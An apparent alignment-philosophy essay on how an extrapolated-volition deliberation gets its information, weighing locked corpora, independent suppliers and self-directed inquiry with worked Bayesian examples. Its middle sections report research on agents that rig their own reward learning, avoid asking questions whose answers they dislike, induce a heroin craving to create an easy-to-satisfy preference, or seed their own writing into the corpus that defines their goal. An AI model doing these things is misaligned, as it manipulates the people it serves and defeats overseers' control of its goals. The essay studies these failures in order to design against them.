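# Where an Idealized Deliberation Gets Its Information: Fixed Corpora, Independent Suppliers and Self-Directed Inquiry

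## What an extrapolation needs to be told

Value extrapolation means working out what people would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge and more time to think. Moral philosophers use it to analyse what is good for a person. Some AI researchers want to use it to set the goal of a powerful AI system. They would instruct the system to do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, instead of giving it a hand-written list of values. The people in that instruction are hypothetical, idealized deliberators who know only what somebody, or some part of the system, supplies to them.

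### The "knew more" clause

The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. The AI would act where the extrapolated wishes of humankind agree. Yudkowsky illustrated "knew more" with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was.

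It doesn't matter who informs Fred here, because he needs only one short fact and no way of phrasing it would change his answer. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and asks him a harder question, what the code of a beneficial AI should look like. This Fred would need to learn whole disciplines and new skills, and he would need answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. A crash course would take years, and Freds who had lived through different events would probably write different AIs. Yudkowsky does not say who would decide what the course teaches.

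Yudkowsky's extrapolating procedure starts from a model of Fred's mind and whatever else the AI knows, such as the location of the diamond. When a reader asked how one extrapolates what a person would think, he described an ideal for the AI to approximate, in which someone reaches into your mind, inserts new knowledge, has you think for a year, and watches what your opinions become after fifty years of growing up. He left open which knowledge would be inserted. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes deliberators who know everything the AI knows. It also lists "know more" among the terms that seem "complicated and value-laden".

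Giving the deliberators "everything the AI knows" still leaves choices to make. What an AI knows depends on what it has investigated, so the AI would have shaped the knowledge that defines its own goal. Human minds also take in information one piece at a time. Deliberators who must absorb all of it need either a reading order or minds quite unlike ours, and somebody has to specify that order or those minds.

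A defender of the proposal could appeal to what Yudkowsky calls "spread", the unpredictability of an extrapolated wish. He wants the AI to leave options open, or even shut down, where the spread is too great. If Fred's answer depended on his syllabus, the dependence would show up as spread and the AI would hold back. This helps only after someone has chosen the range of syllabuses over which to measure spread.

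The other reply is that the deliberators can repair the arrangement themselves. The starting procedure need only be satisfactory, since people extrapolated by it can then choose a better one. I think this is the stronger reply, but "knew more" comes too early in the process to benefit fully from it. Yudkowsky warns against defining a quality by asking what people with more of that quality would choose. His example of a sound order starts with knowing more and thinking faster before asking for a definition of wisdom. The deliberators need some supply of knowledge before they can improve on it, and he grants that the programmers' starting choices may have a huge effect on where humanity ends up.

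### Full-information accounts of a person's good

Philosophers reached the same clause by different reasoning. Peter Railton's 1986 paper "Moral Realism" starts from the ordinary doubt of a person who desires something and wonders whether it is really part of her good. In the passage that *Ideal Decisions* (2005) quotes, Railton traces such doubts to a feeling that we know too little about the thing, ourselves or our world, or that we are reasoning badly about what we do know. The natural remedy is to imagine having the missing knowledge and reasoning well.

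The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes how Railton idealizes an actual person, A. He imagines A+, a version of A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full information about his constitution, history and circumstances, including the laws of nature that bear on them. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if he were in A's position, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because A+ has lost needs that A still has. For instance, A might do well to seek advice, but A+ doesn't need any. A theory that defined A's good by what A+ wants for himself would miss A's need for advice, a kind of mistake philosophers call the conditional fallacy.

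Norlin (1995), reviewing a critique of such theories by the philosopher Connie Rosati, compares them with a standard account of colour. A thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of viewer under certain conditions. Similarly, a thing is good for you if it would look good to you under certain conditions, most importantly that you are well informed. The theories differ on how well informed you must be. Full-information accounts require you to know everything about your options, whereas weaker versions require only what you are capable of knowing or, in Richard Brandt's version, the information available. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm connected this work to machine ethics by recommending ideal preference theories of value as a promising approach.

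Rosati argues that to appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, an adviser needs sensibilities that the actual person may lack. An adviser who could fully appreciate both might have no settled character left from which to prefer either. Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such an adviser to be impossible, and that seems fair. But Rosati's example differs greatly from Fred's boxes, because vivid knowledge of a way of life can change the person who receives it. Whoever supplies that knowledge therefore influences what kind of person does the judging.

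How much a bad briefing matters depends on what makes an answer right. *Ideal Decisions* poses the question as a variant of Plato's Euthyphro dilemma: is something in my interest because my idealized self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is in my interest? If the interest comes first, a badly briefed idealized self has made an ordinary mistake, and other evidence might expose it. *On the limits of idealized values* discusses idealizing subjectivism, the view that the idealized attitudes are what make the thing valuable. On that view, two suppliers with different briefings would make different things valuable, and no further fact would determine which briefing was wrong. An AI that takes the deliberators' conclusion as its goal is in much the same position whichever view is correct, because it will pursue whatever conclusion it gets.

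### Store, selection and presentation

"Knew more" covers several decisions that designers can make separately. The **store** is everything the deliberators could in principle learn from their sources. **Selection** is the choice of which items from the store reach them, and in what order. **Presentation** is the form each item takes, including its wording, vividness and length.

Fred's case contains all of these. The store includes the fact about box B, and a helpful friend selects it. Yudkowsky suggests the friend might then, among other things, advise Fred to ask for box B or open both boxes to let him look. Advice and inspection lead to the same choice when a diamond is at stake, but they may not in less simple matters. Arbital gives the example of a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help would be to predict what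 this person would ask for after learning about circular preferences. The page says the answer might vary wildly with how one explains the concept, and in that case recommends a simpler method, such as letting the person choose among all the toppings at once.

With a fixed corpus, the designers choose the information before they define the extrapolation and add nothing later. An independent supplier is a separate system that answers factual questions and gains nothing from any particular conclusion. In self-directed inquiry, the deliberators choose the information themselves, as in some proposals that simulate people reflecting.

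| Design | Store | Who selects | Presentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed corpus | Settled in advance, then closed | Left open | Inherited from the documents, unless someone summarizes them |
| Independent supplier | Left open | The supplier | Usually the supplier's wording |
| Self-directed inquiry | Left open | The deliberators | Depends on the sources they consult |

A fixed corpus therefore does not fully determine what information the deliberators get. If it holds ten million documents, the hundred they read must still be selected, and even a flawless supplier can pass on only what its store contains.

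### Ten findings about insects

We can measure the effect of each part with a small invented case, in which a panel of idealized deliberators must decide whether the interests of insects count morally. Advocates of extrapolation do leave questions like this to the extrapolation. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. Arbital argues against including mammals among those whose wishes the AI extrapolates, partly because if people would predictably come to favour including them after more thought, the extrapolation will reveal that. But it will reveal that only if the extrapolated people encounter the considerations that would change their minds.

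Suppose that exactly ten relevant findings exist. All are true, they are independent of one another, and they carry equal weight. Six favour the view that insects' interests count, and four tell against it. Each favourable finding doubles the odds and each unfavourable one halves them. The panel starts at even odds, so after reading *f* favourable and *a* unfavourable findings it holds

odds = 2^(*f* − *a*), and probability = odds / (1 + odds).

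Reading all ten gives odds of 2^6 / 2^4 = 64/16, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.80. Suppose instead that a supplier shows the panel only four of the ten.

| Favourable shown | Unfavourable shown | Odds that interests count | Probability | Ways to pick such a set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 80 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 90 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 24 |
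| 0 | 4 | 1 to 16 | 0.06 | 1 |

A supplier can move the panel from near certainty on one side to near certainty on the other without stating anything false. A poor result does not require bad intent, either. Of the 210 ways to pick four findings, 115 leave the panel at even odds or lower, so a supplier who picked at random would produce that result more than half the time.

Order and presentation can do similar damage. If the panel stops reading once it is 80 per cent sure either way, it will stop at 0.80 if the first two findings are favourable and at 0.20 if they are unfavourable. If it reads everything, but vivid writing leads it to give the four unfavourable findings double weight, each of them quarters the odds. The final odds are then 64/256, or 1 to 4, and the panel ends at a probability of 0.20 after reading the same ten true findings that should have brought it to 0.80.

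These figures assume that the panel counts only what it has read and infers nothing from what is missing. A panel would do better if it knew that ten findings exist and that the supplier shows four favourable ones whenever it can. Suppose a finding comes out favourable with probability 2/3 if insects' interests count and 1/3 if they do not, which is why each favourable finding, taken alone, doubles the odds. Four favourable findings from this supplier show only that at least four of the ten are favourable. The chance of that is about 0.98 if the interests count and 0.44 if they do not. The evidence therefore multiplies the odds by about 2.2 instead of 16, and the panel's probability that the interests count ends at 0.69 instead of 0.94. The simpler assumption fits deliberators who cannot learn that anything lies outside their reading, which is a real possibility in a hypothetical deliberation.

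### Persuading a panel that knows

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that awareness of the selection is not a complete defence. In its example, a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants just verdicts. Both initially believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but the law requires him to report the full outcome truthfully.

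The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 per cent of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with a partly informative investigation. It always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant, and for an innocent one it returns "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" otherwise.

Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty and 70 innocent. The investigation returns "guilty" for all 30 of the guilty and for 3/7 of the 70 innocent, which is another 30. So the judge sees 60 "guilty" results, half of them correct. By Bayes's rule her probability of guilt after such a result is

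0.3 / (0.3 + 3/7 × 0.7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

which is just enough to convict, since the model settles ties in the prosecutor's favour. The other 40 defendants are innocent and go free. The judge convicts 60 per cent although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty, and although she knows exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The prosecutor can secure convictions in at most 60 per cent of cases. A rational judge's belief in guilt after seeing the evidence must average out to her belief before seeing it, which here is 0.3. If she convicts only when her belief is at least 0.5, the share of convictions can be at most 0.3/0.5. Rationality places no other constraint on the spread of her later beliefs, so the prosecutor can choose any spread with that average.

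The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Acquitting everyone would have given her 70 correct verdicts in 100, and with the investigation she still gets 70, by convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. *Exploitative informing*, a philosophy paper that recasts the example as a large farm's weekly claims on small farms' land, argues that such an informant exploits the judge even while telling the truth, withholding nothing and keeping no part of the arrangement secret. Refusing to listen is not clearly a remedy, because a standard theorem holds that free evidence cannot lower the expected value of a rational agent's decisions. The judge is indeed no worse off by her own lights, but the innocent defendants are worse off.

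The same calculation applies to the insect panel. Suppose the panel starts with a probability of 0.5 that insects' interests count, and will count them only if that probability reaches 0.80. A study that settled the matter would get it there half the time. A supplier who wants a yes can instead commission a study that comes out favourable whenever the interests count and in a quarter of the cases where they do not. That study comes out favourable 62.5 per cent of the time, and each favourable result raises the panel's probability to 0.5/0.625, or 0.80. Choosing the study is a form of selection if the store includes the results of studies that nobody has yet run, even though the supplier has not picked among existing findings.

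Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot conceal or distort a result once he has it, so his power over the judge depends on other things. He prefers one verdict, he can fit the investigation to the case and to what the judge already believes, and, in the situation that *Exploitative informing* singles out, the judge cannot feasibly gather evidence herself. An independent supplier would have no preferred verdict. A fixed corpus could not be tailored in this way, provided that its compilers did not have the question in view. Self-directed inquiry would let the judge run the investigation. These are reasons to take all three designs seriously, though each also has drawbacks.

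### Yardsticks for the comparison

**Staleness** is error caused by a store that predates relevant discoveries or corrections. If a catalogue correctly lists Fred's diamond in box B and someone later moves it to box A, a Fred who relies on the catalogue will ask for box B, which is now empty, however carefully he reasons. For each design, we need to know how such errors enter and whether anything can correct them.

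A **hidden choice** is a decision by the designer or a component that affects the result without appearing as a value judgment. In the insect case, one such choice is the number of findings the panel reads, which looks like a matter of convenience but affects how far a supplier can move the panel. With four findings, a supplier can put the panel anywhere from 0.06 to 0.94, while with nine the range shrinks to 0.67 to 0.89. The 80 per cent stopping rule and the wording of the findings are also hidden choices.

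**Loss of relevant knowledge** occurs when information that would have changed the deliberators' conclusion exists but never reaches them. This can happen even when the store is up to date, because nobody selected the information or because the deliberators did not know to ask for it. In the insect case, the loss is the difference between the panel's final probability and 0.80. It can be measured this way only because the example stipulates a complete list of ten findings. A real designer has no such list and would have to judge the loss from how the information is supplied.

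## Defining and locking a fixed body of knowledge

To build a fixed corpus, the designers decide what kinds of material belong in it, choose a date, and collect everything of those kinds that exists by then. They store the collection or publish a cryptographic hash of it. They then define the AI's goal as doing what certain people would want after a specified deliberation that draws only on this collection. From then on they refuse all additions, even corrections of known mistakes.

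A cryptographic hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits whatever the file's size. Changing even a comma in the file will almost certainly change the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given string. The designers can therefore publish the hash of the corpus, and anyone who later receives a copy can recalculate the hash to check that the copy is unaltered. The designers still need to keep copies of the corpus, because nobody can rebuild it from the hash.

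The hash covers only the files, but what the deliberators read also depends on translations, search tools and, if the corpus contains scanned pages, the software that turns scans into text. An AI that could choose the search tool could change what the insect panel reads without altering any document, so the designers would have to lock the software and translations as well.

### Where to draw the boundary

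The philosopher Richard Brandt needed a boundary of this kind for his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*. He proposed replacing talk of what is good with talk of what it is rational to desire. His test for a desire is "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the desire with relevant information. Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading, because Brandt kept only those parts of real therapies that confront a patient with facts and logic.

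Brandt limits relevant information to what is available at the time. His criterion, which Velleman (1988) quotes in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, includes "the propositions accepted by the science of" the person's day, any further factual propositions justified by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. This is less than the full or perfect information that Railton and Henry Sidgwick require (Murphy 1999).

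The narrower standard suits Brandt's purpose, which was to replace value-laden claims with claims that evidence can test. Nobody can test what a person would want if she knew everything, since nobody knows everything, but psychologists could at least investigate how she responds to facts already on record. A designer has a more practical reason to adopt this standard, because a file cannot contain all knowledge. However, a desire that rests on an error in the science of the day will pass the test.

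Applying the criterion takes judgment, which affects the result. Suppose that three of the six findings in favour of insects come from a new line of research that most entomologists do not yet accept. A corpus of accepted science would then hold three favourable findings and four unfavourable ones. The panel would end at odds of 2^(3 − 4), or 1 to 2, a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.80. A corpus of everything published would keep all ten findings, but in practice it would also include many false claims. Requiring knowledge to be "publicly accessible" excludes a pesticide company's unpublished trials and anything a beekeeper has noticed but never written down.

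### The same facts in different forms

Velleman objects that fixing the facts does not fix how a person represents them. Suppose a farming practice kills a billion insects a year. One deliberator reads the number in a table, and another watches a film of a single insect dying and then hears that this happens a billion times a year. Both learn the same fact, but they may end up with different desires. A definition that specifies only the facts does not determine which of these deliberators it refers to.

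Brandt required the person to represent each item of information repeatedly, at an appropriate time and in an "ideally vivid way". According to Sennett, Brandt also excluded the influence of another person's prestige, evaluative language, outside rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Sennett says he wanted to keep values from entering with the facts by any route.

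A designer could copy these exclusions, for example by removing authors' names from the corpus. Removing evaluative language would be more drastic, because it would take out most moral philosophy and much fiction. The insect panel would then learn about nerve cells but never read an argument about cruelty. Even then, the exclusions don't settle whether the table or the film is the ideally vivid form, since the film shows one insect vividly but conveys little about a billion.

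Attending to one vivid fact can also leave less attention for others. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter by the philosopher Adrian Piper, reports Brandt's admission that nobody can properly picture every feature of the options at once, or even give them all equal attention. Brandt advises representing the outcomes and their probabilities as vividly and as equally as possible, and accepting that finite minds will fall short of ideal rationality. That is reasonable advice for a person making a decision. An idealized deliberator could have a larger mind, but its designers would then have to specify how strongly a film influences it compared with a number.

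They would also have to specify how often it repeats each fact, because repetition can wear a desire down. Brandt answered worries of this kind by saying that he had framed his test "to keep some touch with reality", so that a desire counts as irrational only to the extent that repetition would actually diminish it. Piper replies in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that this is no real distinction, because what repetition "would" do is already imagined. The reply has more force against value extrapolation than against Brandt, whose subject could actually try the repetition. Nobody ever goes through the extrapolated reading, so the designers simply choose the number of repetitions.

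Some desires will survive any presentation of information. Sennett's examples are the compulsive eater who knows the dangers and the alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his family and his job. Brandt accepted that, on his definition, a desire is rational if it was learned so firmly in childhood that nothing can extinguish it. Sennett considers this a serious mistake. A designer who agrees with Sennett needs a standard for setting such desires aside, which adding documents to the corpus will not provide.

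Running the deliberation under several presentations and keeping only the conclusions reached under all of them would at least expose the problem. In the insect case, the AI would get no answer, because plain and vivid versions of the same ten findings led to 0.80 and 0.20.

### Estimates of what informed citizens would think

Political scientists already estimate what a population would want if it knew more, using a list of facts they choose beforehand. They call these estimates "enlightened preferences". Scott Althaus's 2003 book *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* applies the approach to opinion surveys. Researchers ask people about their opinions and background (income, education, region and so on) and quiz them on some facts. They then fit a statistical model that predicts each opinion from background and quiz score. The model lets the effect of the score differ between groups,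 since knowledge may push rich and poor in opposite directions. Finally, they set everyone's quiz score to the maximum in the model, leave backgrounds unchanged, and average the predicted opinions.

Nobody learns anything in this procedure. The people in each group who already know the answers stand in for what the others would think.

The estimated shifts are moderate. Larry Bartels applied a version of the method to American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in his 1996 article "Uninformed Votes", using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each voter seemed instead of a quiz. The average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters.

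An invented survey shows how much such an estimate depends on the list. A thousand people, half from cities and half from the countryside, say whether the law should protect insects, and 430 say yes. Everyone also takes two quizzes, one on insect biology and one on crops and pests. Each quiz has only a high and a low score, to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Quiz | Group | High scorers in favour | Low scorers in favour |
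| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insect biology | City | 140 of 200 | 120 of 300 |
| Insect biology | Countryside | 50 of 100 | 120 of 400 |
| Crops and pests | City | 60 of 150 | 200 of 350 |
| Crops and pests | Countryside | 75 of 250 | 95 of 250 |

On the biology quiz, 70 per cent of high scorers in the city and 50 per cent in the countryside favour protecting insects. Giving everyone the high score puts enlightened support at 60 per cent, compared with actual support of 43 per cent. On the quiz about crops, the figures for high scorers are 40 and 30 per cent, and enlightened support is 35 per cent. Both calculations use the same people and opinions, and both answer keys are accurate. Whoever picked the quiz therefore decided whether enlightened citizens would protect insects, but may have thought the choice was technical.

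The choice of background questions matters too, though less in this example. A researcher who used the biology quiz but ignored the difference between city and countryside would get 63 per cent. A bigger worry is that some people learned about insect biology because they already cared about insects. The model will count their concern as an effect of knowledge unless the survey measures it separately.

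*Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) proves that, without further assumptions, experiments that give people a reason to inform themselves and then observe their choices can reveal very little. In the paper's model, each person has some value for a product but does not yet know it, and can learn it at a finite cost. The researcher wants to learn a statistic of these informed values, such as their average or the share of people who would buy at a given price, and may recruit any number of people and spend any amount of money to do so.

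A statistic is strongly elicitable if some experiment determines it, as the sample grows, for every possible distribution of values and in every equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody expects to do better by changing only their own part. The only strongly elicitable statistics are constants, which have the same value in every population and so carry no information about any of them. This holds even when part of the population is well informed from the start.

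A statistic is weakly elicitable if at least one equilibrium reveals it and no equilibrium leaves the researcher with a worse estimate than if nobody had learned anything. Only the population's average value and rescalings of it meet this definition. To elicit the average, the researcher asks people to name the most they would pay, under rules that reward honesty. Before they answer, they bet on the group's average answer. The bets make learning worthwhile, and people keep learning until their remaining errors are uncorrelated, so the errors cancel in a large sample.

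Knowing a policy's average value is often not enough for an extrapolation, because the average doesn't show whether an informed majority would support the policy. Suppose that a policy benefits 60 people by 1 unit each and costs 40 people 2 units each. The average value is (60 − 80)/100, or −0.2, and an informed majority supports the policy. If the policy instead benefits 40 people by 1 unit each and costs 60 people 1 unit each, the average is still −0.2, but the majority opposes it. Yudkowsky would have the extrapolated majority settle questions such as citizenship for chimpanzees, so the average would not be enough to answer them. Camara and colleagues describe a voting scheme that pays people for predicting the margin, but its simplest version, plain majority rule, requires a strong simplifying assumption.

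Their theorems concern what people's choices reveal, so they limit anyone who hopes to check an AI's model of human minds by informing a sample of real people and seeing whether they choose as the AI predicted. The theorems would not directly limit an AI that could model human minds in detail.

### What the lock secures

The lock protects against an AI steering towards a different goal, but so far it has solved none of the problems of content. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that pursue a goal while they are still learning what it is. The goal is a reward function, which assigns a score to each complete course of events. If the agent's actions affect which reward function it ends up with, it has an incentive to steer towards one that is easy to satisfy.

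They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment. Write *R* for a reward function, *h* for a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and *μ* for a possible environment. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule *η*, giving probabilities of reward functions in each environment, such that for every *R* and *h*

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *η*, *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*), summed over all *μ*.

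The agent's actions can change the second factor, which is its opinion about which environment it is in. They cannot change the first.

In the paper's running example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which career the first parent it asks recommends. Banking is the easier way to earn reward. If the child knows that its parents agree but doesn't know which career they favor, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable. If it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, and Armstrong and colleagues call the process riggable.

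In the intermediate case, every combination of answers is equally likely. Asking one parent rather than the other does not make "banker" any more probable, so the process is unriggable, but the child's choice of parent still determines the answer whenever the parents disagree. The paper's chess example shows why this weaker property is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent receives a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Either way, white and black are equally likely to be the side it wants to win, but it will choose the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

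They then ran the career example on a small grid, with agents that learned by trial and error. Reaching the money was worth 10 under the banker's reward function and reaching the stethoscope was worth 1 under the doctor's, with a small penalty for each step. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent's reward function stayed half banker and half doctor until it asked a parent, so it never asked. It went straight for the money and scored 4.9 by its own reward function, but −0.1 by the one its parents would have given it. A second agent, whose goal was defined as whatever the mother would say, fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

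If the corpus is fixed, the AI's goal has to refer to what the corpus contains, whether or not the AI has read it. If the goal depended on what the AI had read so far, the AI could avoid reading inconvenient pages.

The same motive explains why the designers refuse later additions. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that gives equal weight to baking cakes and to causing deaths, and can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can ask which is right, and has worked out that the answer would be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1, but if it doesn't, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5 (half of 3), so it doesn't ask. If cakes had been the easier option, it would have been eager to ask. An AI with some say over what enters its corpus would face this temptation with every proposed addition.

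Fixing the store of information before the agent acts removes the temptation to tamper with it. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal, provided it properly obeys the instruction. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward function itself. The instruction becomes safe again if it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. The agent can still write on the paper, but doing so gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

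A locked corpus resembles the first envelope, except that the envelope contains the goal itself, while the corpus contains only information from which an extrapolation must work out a goal. The extrapolation also needs at least a description of the initial deliberators and a procedure that covers selection, presentation and the deliberation itself. If the AI's actions can affect either of these, the goal depends on those actions, however well the designers have locked the documents. The procedure would have to be a sealed deliberation, which takes no input from the AI whose goal it defines.

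Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the designers have to get a great deal right beforehand, because a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Even "asking" and "parent" would need definitions. "Accepted by the science of the day" would be no easier to define, and any mistakes in the definition would stay in place, while the corpus would continue to lack later discoveries.

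### Heroin and the rule for reading evidence

Locking out the AI's influence does not guarantee that the AI reads the evidence correctly. In Armstrong's heroin model, an AI can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person will desperately seek more if the AI forces it on them and will make moderate efforts to avoid it otherwise. The AI is unsure what the person prefers but treats the preference as a historical fact that it cannot alter. Some possible preferences are simple, such as a mild or strong preference for avoiding heroin. Others are conditional, such as strongly wanting heroin if the AI has forced it on them and mildly wanting to avoid it otherwise.

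An outcome scores 2 if it satisfies a strong preference and 1 if it satisfies a mild one, and it loses the same amounts if it frustrates them. The AI initially assigns a probability of 0.45 to a strong preference for avoiding heroin and 0.45 to a mild one. These contribute 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) = −1.35 to the expected score for forcing heroin on the person, and +1.35 to the expected score for leaving the person alone. The remaining 0.10 of probability can change either figure by at most 0.2, so the AI leaves the person alone.

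Suppose that, before acting, the AI learns how the person would behave in each case. It assumes that people act rationally on their preferences. Only the conditional preference described above then fits both predictions. Under that preference, forcing heroin on the person scores 2 and leaving them alone scores 1, so the AI forces the drug on them.

The AI is still following its own rule that preferences are fixed, because in its model the person always had this conditional preference and the AI has only discovered it. The process also meets the formal definition of uninfluenceable learning, because the reward function depends only on the person's dispositions, which are part of the environment. The fault is in *η*, the rule that turns facts about the environment into a reward function. The injection actually overwrites what the person wanted, but the AI gains by producing the craving because,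 under *η*, the craving is evidence of a preference that the AI can easily satisfy.

A better rule would account for the fact that someone forced to take heroin will seek more of it whatever they wanted before. The prediction about forced heroin would then be no evidence of the person's original preferences. That leaves the prediction of moderate avoidance, which fits simple mild avoidance (0.45) and some conditional preferences (at most 0.10 together). The probability of simple mild avoidance is therefore at least 0.45/0.55, or 9/11. Leaving the person alone scores 1 in every remaining case. Forcing heroin scores at most 9/11 × (−1) + 2/11 × 2, or about −0.45, so the AI leaves the person alone.

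The AI cannot discover the better rule by gathering more data, because any behaviour is compatible with perfect rationality if the preferences behind it are complicated enough. In this model, better predictions made the AI behave worse. Banning conditional preferences would not work either. If the AI gave someone a single sock, the person might go looking for another. The pattern is the same as with heroin, but here it seems right to say that they want a second sock because they have the first.

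Locking the corpus earlier would not have helped. The AI made its mistake before it acted, using true predictions about human behaviour, and it could have learned much the same about addiction from a medical library decades old. So the designers must lock the rule that connects behaviour with preference as well as the corpus, and they must get the rule right, because locking it won't correct it. They must also specify that the deliberators are people whom the AI has not yet altered, perhaps by pointing to them at a past date. Otherwise the AI could influence the result by altering the deliberators, even with the corpus locked.

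### Material planted before the lock

People who learn that a corpus will determine a powerful AI's goal have a reason to write for it. These contributors may have a particular question in mind even if the compilers never did.

Suppose that someone who farms insects adds three fabricated unfavourable studies to the literature before the lock. The panel then reads six favourable findings and seven unfavourable ones, and ends at odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of 0.33. The ten real findings alone would have taken it to 0.80. Publishing one real unfavourable finding under four names would have the same effect if the panel took the reports to be independent. Checking the hash would not reveal either problem, because a match shows only that the corpus has not changed since the lock.

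A suspicious panel can do better. Suppose it assumes that a quarter of all reports are plants and that every plant is unfavourable. As before, a genuine finding is favourable with probability 2/3 if insects' interests count and 1/3 if they do not. An unfavourable report then turns up with probability 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2 if the interests count, and 1/4 + 3/4 × 2/3 = 3/4 if they do not, so each one divides the odds that they count by 1.5 instead of 2. After all thirteen reports the odds are 2^6/1.5^7, or about 3.7 to 1. The panel's probability that the interests count is then 0.79, almost exactly what it should be.

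If nobody planted anything, though, a panel with the same suspicion discounts four honest findings and arrives at odds of 2^6/1.5^4, or about 12.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.93. The assumed rate of planting affects the conclusion as much as many of the facts do, and somebody has to supply it. The panel might try to estimate the rate from the corpus itself, but that estimate may be unreliable because a skilled forger would have anticipated it.

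The designers could instead pick a date before anyone knew of the plan, and use an archive that independent libraries had already copied by then, so that nobody could have written anything in it with the plan in mind. The corpus would lack everything discovered between that date and the day the designers wrote the goal. Moving the date a year earlier for more protection would exclude another year of discoveries.

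Forgers who contribute files can also attack the hash, because preparing two files with the same hash is much easier than finding a second file to match an existing hash. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Someone who could do this with the function the designers used might submit a harmless version before the lock and substitute the other one later. No such pair is known for SHA-256, and comparing full copies of the corpus would expose the switch anyway.

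The AI itself may be the hardest contributor to exclude. A corpus is fixed only relative to an agent that had not acted before the lock. If the AI, or an earlier version of it, was already answering questions and drafting papers while the designers were collecting documents, some of its output will be in the corpus. Its goal then depends partly on its own past behaviour, and when it wrote those documents it was in the same position as the agent that expects somebody to open the envelope in an hour.

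## How a fixed body of knowledge goes out of date

Closing the corpus prevents later tampering but also excludes everything people learn afterwards. This could deprive the insect panel of knowledge in several ways, which need different remedies.

The simplest loss is a discovery made after the corpus is locked. If two of the six favourable findings came after that point, the panel would read four findings on each side and stay at even odds, instead of reaching a probability of 0.80.

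Corrections made after the lock can do the same damage. If the corpus held all ten findings plus two unfavourable studies whose authors withdrew them a year after the lock, the panel would read six reports on each side and again end at 0.50. The panel would find this harder to allow for than a missing discovery, because it can see that research on a subject is unfinished but cannot tell which studies will later be withdrawn.

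A corpus can also predate a relevant question. It might contain all ten findings, scattered through papers on pesticides and beekeeping written before anyone had asked whether insects' interests count. The deliberators could think of the question themselves, but they still could not read the studies that people would have run if someone had asked it earlier.

Finally, even a complete and accurate corpus lacks facts about things that did not exist when it was compiled. No entomologist in 1950 could have described conditions on an insect farm that opened in 2020. Nobody has made a mistake in this case, just as nobody has when someone moves Fred's diamond after the catalogue goes to print.

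### How often medicine reverses itself

Medicine has unusually good records of corrections, because researchers run trials of treatments that doctors already use. In *A Decade of Reversal*, Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed the articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40 per cent), the evidence went against the practice. The other 217 either supported it or were inconclusive.

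*Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* defines a reversal as the discovery that a current practice is ineffective or harmful. In the usual kind of progress, by contrast, a better treatment replaces a good one. One of the paper's examples of a reversal is the use of drugs such as flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. A later survey, *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, covered further years of the same journal and fifteen years of two others, and identified 396 reversals.

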